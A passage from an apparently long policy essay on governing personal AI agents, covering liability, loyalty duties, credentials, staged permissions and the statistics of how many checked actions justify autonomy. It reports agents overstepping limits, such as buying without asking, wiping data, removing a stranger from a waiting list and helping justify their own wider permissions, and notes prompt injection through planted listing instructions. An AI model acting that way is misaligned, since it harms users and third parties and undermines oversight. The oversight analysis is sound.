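The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help users sooner. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation for destroyed personal data without proving negligence, if the product was defective. Someone whose agent wiped her private photos might have a claim. The directive wouldn't cover a lost deposit, because that loss is purely financial. El Balad reports that the UK's Law Commission has also proposed treating software as a product.

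### Trust, lawsuits and duties of loyalty

Zuckerberg bases his case against industry-wide safety standards on the threat of legal claims and the need for customers' trust. Meta's advertising of Muse's safeguards gives his case some support. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love an agent but doesn't trust any of the available ones with his accounts. Companies would have to make safer products to win him as a customer.

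Most customers, though, can't judge those products as Kovetz can. He also thinks the leading companies rushed their agents to market without enough security, which suggests that competition rewards speed as well as trust. Customers can punish a failure only if they hear about it. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025, with a median of 70 days before an incident came to light. Incidents that nobody discovered are missing from the record.

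Legal risk is a weak incentive when losses are small and the terms exclude liability for most of them. If 10,000 American users each lost $200 through Muse, their losses would total $2 million, but hardly any of them would sue. The British case gives Zuckerberg's argument more support, because Meta improved its terms under existing consumer law. But a regulator had to intervene, and it could do so before any customer had lost money.

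Genasci Smith and colleagues want American law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and run consumer agents, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that harm those users. They would also need informed consent to use a user's data for anything beyond the task. If the trip agent's maker earned a commission from one booking site, the agent couldn't secretly pick a more expensive room there. Market pressure does little to prevent this, because the user never sees the cheaper rooms.

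A duty of loyalty wouldn't have prevented Operator's egg purchase, which was a mistake and, as far as anyone knows, earned OpenAI nothing. For errors like that, the brief proposes mandatory consent before certain high-stakes actions, and reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, when agents cause serious harm. It rejects requiring consent for every action because that would defeat the purpose of an agent. But even limited consent could hurt users if companies treat a careless tap as agreement to bear the loss.

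Vogel's proposals deal with that more directly. She wants companies to decide before launch who investigates an agent's unauthorised actions, who can stop them and how users get their money back. She also wants specific permissions, so that access to an inbox doesn't include sending mail, and independent tests of whether agents ask before acting. These commitments would be voluntary, so a company that finds them expensive can ignore them.

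A technical standard could make some of these limits enforceable. Genasci Smith and colleagues suggest giving agents short-lived credentials that identify the user, the company in control and what the user has authorised. A booking site could then refuse a payment from an agent that only had permission to search. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would have the American standards agency develop such credentials and the FTC keep a register of trusted agent providers. The June draft doesn't require registered companies to use the credentials.

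## Proposals for extending an agent's permissions in stages

A credential that lets an agent search but not pay can be widened later. Several researchers and government agencies propose that an agent start with few permissions and gain more as evidence accumulates, one kind of action at a time. For example, an agent might be allowed to message hosts without asking but still have to ask before every payment.

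*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes four stages for each skill. The agent first watches how a person does the job, then writes drafts that have no outside effect. Later it proposes actions that take effect once the person approves them, and finally it acts alone under monitoring. Moving a skill up a stage requires a low rate of corrections and a person's recorded consent, but the software moves it back down automatically when quality drops. Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, a company that develops controls for agents. Their small pilot measured the quality of an agent's output, so it isn't evidence that moving skills up this way is safe.

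Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add a ceiling that no record of success can raise. If the user has set a limit of €300 for lodging, a good record might let the agent spend up to €300 without asking, but only she could raise the limit to €400. An agent produces much of the evidence about its own performance, so without a ceiling it could help justify extending its own permissions. An agent that judges for itself which permissions the user has already given, as OpenAI's dots do, raises a similar concern.

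### How programmers loosened their own agents

Programmers have been going through similar stages on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people who signed up after 19 September 2025 used Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default.

People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions.

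Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when necessary. It therefore advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action. This reading is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more partly because they take on harder jobs. The interruption rate also does not measure how many harmful actions people stopped. Users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent.

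These users are a poor guide to someone trying her first personal agent. To reach 750 sessions in the five months before the study appeared, a person had to start about five a day. Someone who gives an agent five household jobs a week would take almost three years to reach that number. She also can't test a message to a host before sending it, the way programmers can test code before releasing it. Anthropic warns that people may loosen their supervision more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

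Their agents also take irreversible actions less often. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built, half of them for software engineering, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. On the weekend trip, two of about six steps are irreversible: sending the message and paying the deposit. A user can interrupt an agent only while she is watching it, which she can't do while she cooks.

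### Certificates and phased deployment

Feng and colleagues, who defined the five levels of autonomy, propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, assess an agent's level. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent never operates above a particular level. The body would run its own private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate.

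Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. A developer who added a payment tool would have to renew the certificate, though minor changes might get a quicker review. Renewals could become frequent. OpenAI, for example, replaced Operator's model within four months.

A certificate could show whether an agent asks when it should, which Operator failed to do before buying the eggs. It wouldn't show that the agent's actions are harmless, because an agent that proposes bad bookings but always asks first could still pass. It also sets one maximum level of autonomy for the whole agent, while a trip agent might sensibly search without asking but ask before paying. The test that Feng and colleagues sketch measures how little help an agent needs to finish a task, but an agent that can pay without help may still have good reason to ask first.

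Governments have given similar advice to organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends deploying agents in phases and increasing their access and autonomy step by step. Continuous evaluation should determine when to extend permissions and when to withdraw them after a failure. Designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval, and must not leave that decision to the agent. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated permission.

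The guidance on progressive deployment sets no thresholds, so each organisation has to decide how much evidence is enough to extend an agent's permissions. A company can assign staff to this work, but the provider would have to do most of it for a household.

### How much evidence a stage needs

Suppose an agent has sent *n* messages, someone has checked what each one led to, and none did harm. If the true rate of harmful messages were *r*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

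(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After 50 messages without harm, the harm rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 per cent, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but a record of that length can't show it.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the exact formula to criticise a common rule that lets an agent act without approval after ten clean approvals. Ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 5 per cent takes 59 clean runs, and 0.5 per cent takes 598.

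The acceptable rate of wrong actions depends on how much harm a mistake does. Under Horvitz's rule, with an attentive user, asking stops being worthwhile once the chance of a wrong action falls below the loss from asking divided by the harm of a mistake. Combined with the 3/*n* bound, this means the number of actions an agent must complete without a mistake before it stops asking is about 3 × harm ÷ loss from asking. The table sets the loss from asking at 0.04, the share of the trip's value that a one-minute prompt uses up. The harms are invented and use the same scale.

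| Mistake | Harm | Highest acceptable rate | Clean actions needed | Time for one person, at one a week | Checking time, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled question to a host | 2 | 2% | 150 | 3 years | 12.5 hours |
| Wrong booking, refundable | 4 | 1% | 300 | 6 years | 25 hours |
| Wrong deposit, non-refundable | 20 | 0.2% | 1,500 | 29 years | 125 hours |
| Serious leak or loss | 200 | 0.02% | 15,000 | 288 years | 1,250 hours |

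One person's history therefore can't justify giving an agent much freedom, but a provider's pooled records might. If a million users each took four trips a year, with one deposit per trip, the provider would see about 11,000 deposits a day and could collect 1,500 within hours. One person working full time could check them in about three weeks.

If a rule requires a clean run, an agent that can keep trying may pass by luck. Taneja and Weber's version resets the count to zero whenever the reviewer rejects an action. They calculate that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 5 per cent, the limit, would need 392 approvals, on average, to complete a run of 59. They present this as a drawback of the rule, but it also means that such an agent eventually passes. A provider should set the sample size and the number of attempts in advance.

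The test can also allow for an occasional mistake. A planned sample of 2,400 deposits with at most one wrong supports the same 0.2 per cent limit as 1,500 with none, and is less likely to fail a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, a quarter of the limit, would fail the smaller test about half the time and the larger one about a third of the time.

### Why approvals don't count as checks

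These calculations work only if someone checks the outcome of each action. If an agent proposes 300 deposits, six of them wrong, and users refuse 60 per cent of the wrong ones, as Yan's participants did with unrequested actions, about two wrong deposits will be approved. A provider that counts every approved deposit as correct will record no errors among them.

Taneja and Weber also point out that approved actions show how the agent performs when a reviewer removes some of its mistakes, while the new permission removes the reviewer. They know of no way to work out from the approvals alone how the agent would perform without review. A provider could get a better estimate by recording which room the agent would have booked, letting the user choose for herself, and comparing the two.

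A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped looking. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend occasionally planting requests that an attentive person would refuse. Anthropic's study of professional testers included such a request, and most of the testers approved it. Ordinary users might resent being tested this way by their own agents, so a provider would probably do better to run the test with paid volunteers.

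Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. Turan had a language model label 125 programming actions as three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, and the cautious one 45. Real people may disagree less or more than these simulated reviewers did, but a provider that adopted the pragmatic view would report a much better safety record for the same agent.

Pooling users' records can also hide harm to a minority. An average harm rate of 0.1 per cent could mean a rate of 5 per cent for one user in 50 and zero for everyone else. That group might be people hiding from a violent former partner, for whom an address sent to a stranger is dangerous. Pooled records can justify offering a permission to most people, but it should be possible to keep it switched off for a user whose circumstances make it risky.

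### New situations, attackers and rare disasters

The 3/*n* bound applies only to actions like those in the sample. Zhang and Zhang list changes that can make an old permission stale, including a new model, tool or memory, or a helper agent that takes over part of the work. The job can also become riskier while the agent stays the same. For example, when a job moves from browsing to buying, a thousand successful searches are no evidence of how the agent will handle its first payment.

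Permission to delegate should also require separate evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) places passing authority to another agent at a higher level than acting alone.

Attackers make the estimate even less reliable because they deliberately choose unusual cases. A record of 15,000 messages to honest hosts shows almost nothing about how the agent would handle a listing with a planted instruction. A provider needs separate tests in which skilled people attack the agent, and has to repeat them as attack methods improve.

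A low rate of harm also doesn't limit the size of a loss. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance of doing harm at least once. Most people could absorb a €30 overpayment, but not the loss of all their savings. Preventing losses that large requires hard limits, such as a spending cap that the bank enforces. Taneja and Weber would never let some kinds of action run unattended, however good the agent's record, because past success doesn't make a permanent deletion recoverable.

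### A schedule for the weekend trip

The schedule below applies these counts to the default permissions of a trip agent. It assumes that the provider has checked actions from many users and tested the agent against planted instructions, and that the user has set a spending limit herself.

| Action | At first | Evidence for acting without asking | What brings the question back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for rooms | Acts, knowing only the dates and place | None, since a poor search does little harm | A site that wants her name or a login |
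| Put the trip in her calendar | Acts | Tests showing that she can undo the entry weeks later | An entry that invites other people |
| Ask a host about a late arrival | Asks | 150 checked messages | Any detail beyond the dates, arrival time and number of guests |
| Book a refundable room | Asks | 300 checked bookings | A price above her limit, or cancellation terms that the agent can't confirm |
| Pay a non-refundable €240 deposit | Asks | 1,500 checked deposits, and her consent to this kind of payment | A new payee type, a bank transfer or a price above her limit |
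| Mention her friend's operation | Asks every time | No record is enough | Does not apply |

Permissions should be much easier to withdraw than to extend. If a user corrected the agent once, it would go back to asking her before taking that kind of action. If the provider confirmed a serious harm, the agent would go back to asking every user until the provider had found the cause. After a change of model, messages to hosts, refundable bookings and deposits would also return to "ask" until the provider had checked a new sample of each.

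Under this schedule, Matt Robb's agent could have told buyers that the keyboard was available but would have had to ask him before giving out his address.

The counts in the table are minimums, and a cautious provider might want ten times as many. They also depend heavily on how much harm asking does. If the user is often away from her phone when a prompt arrives and loses the room to someone else, asking does more harm, so the agent needs a shorter record. If users catch only 60 per cent of mistakes, removing the prompt takes away less protection, and the required counts fall by 40 per cent. That reduction would be a poor reason to let the agent act without asking, because it arises only from the prompt protecting those users badly.

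Publishing the thresholds in advance would help outsiders judge a change. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for programmers, it published test results with the announcement. With thresholds published beforehand, outsiders would also know which result should stop the change and which later result should reverse it.

### Competition, impatience and the case for waiting

Companies have a strong reason to skip stages. OpenClaw attracted enormous interest with almost no confirmations, and a provider whose agent keeps asking for confirmation for another six months could lose customers to one whose agent doesn't. But a large provider wouldn't need six months for common actions, since it could gather 1,500 deposits in a day and easily afford 125 hours of checking. The delay would be longer for rare actions and for small companies with few users, so a strict rule could entrench the largest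 providers. Small companies could pay testers to create the missing cases, though the testers' trips would only roughly resemble real ones.

Many users will also dislike a restricted agent. Taneja and Weber argue that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them about everything. Their test suggests that stages could help. A coding agent working through 53 add-ons triggered 170 interruptions, and letting ordinary commands run unattended would have removed 145 of them. The other 25 involved actions such as running code from the internet or reading passwords. A personal agent would trigger a different mix of interruptions, but it could search and draft freely while asking about the few consequential steps.

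Some users will want to skip stages, and there is a good case for letting them when they alone bear the loss, such as when a user would rather risk €50 than answer a prompt. But an agent might also disclose a friend's medical news, or make a promise that leads a buyer to drive half an hour to an empty flat. The user can't accept those risks on other people's behalf, so providers should set firmer limits on disclosures and promises than on small purchases.

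A more basic objection is that agents shouldn't have general access to people's accounts yet, even in stages. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the case in which an agent removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and couldn't put that person back. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to review and approve their actions, particularly those that may affect other people. Under this advice, the agent could search for rooms, but the user would look up the dates in her mail herself.

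The schedule above does little to answer this objection, because it mostly governs what an agent does after it has access to her inbox. A provider could first have users type in the dates themselves, and give the agent access to the inbox only after it had a good record on messages and bookings. It could also test the agent on invented mail. Such tests would find some faults without putting anyone at risk but would miss others, as Summer Yue's weeks with a test inbox did. At some point the provider has to try the agent on real accounts. Those who want to wait think it should start with volunteers who understand the risk, using backups and read-only access.
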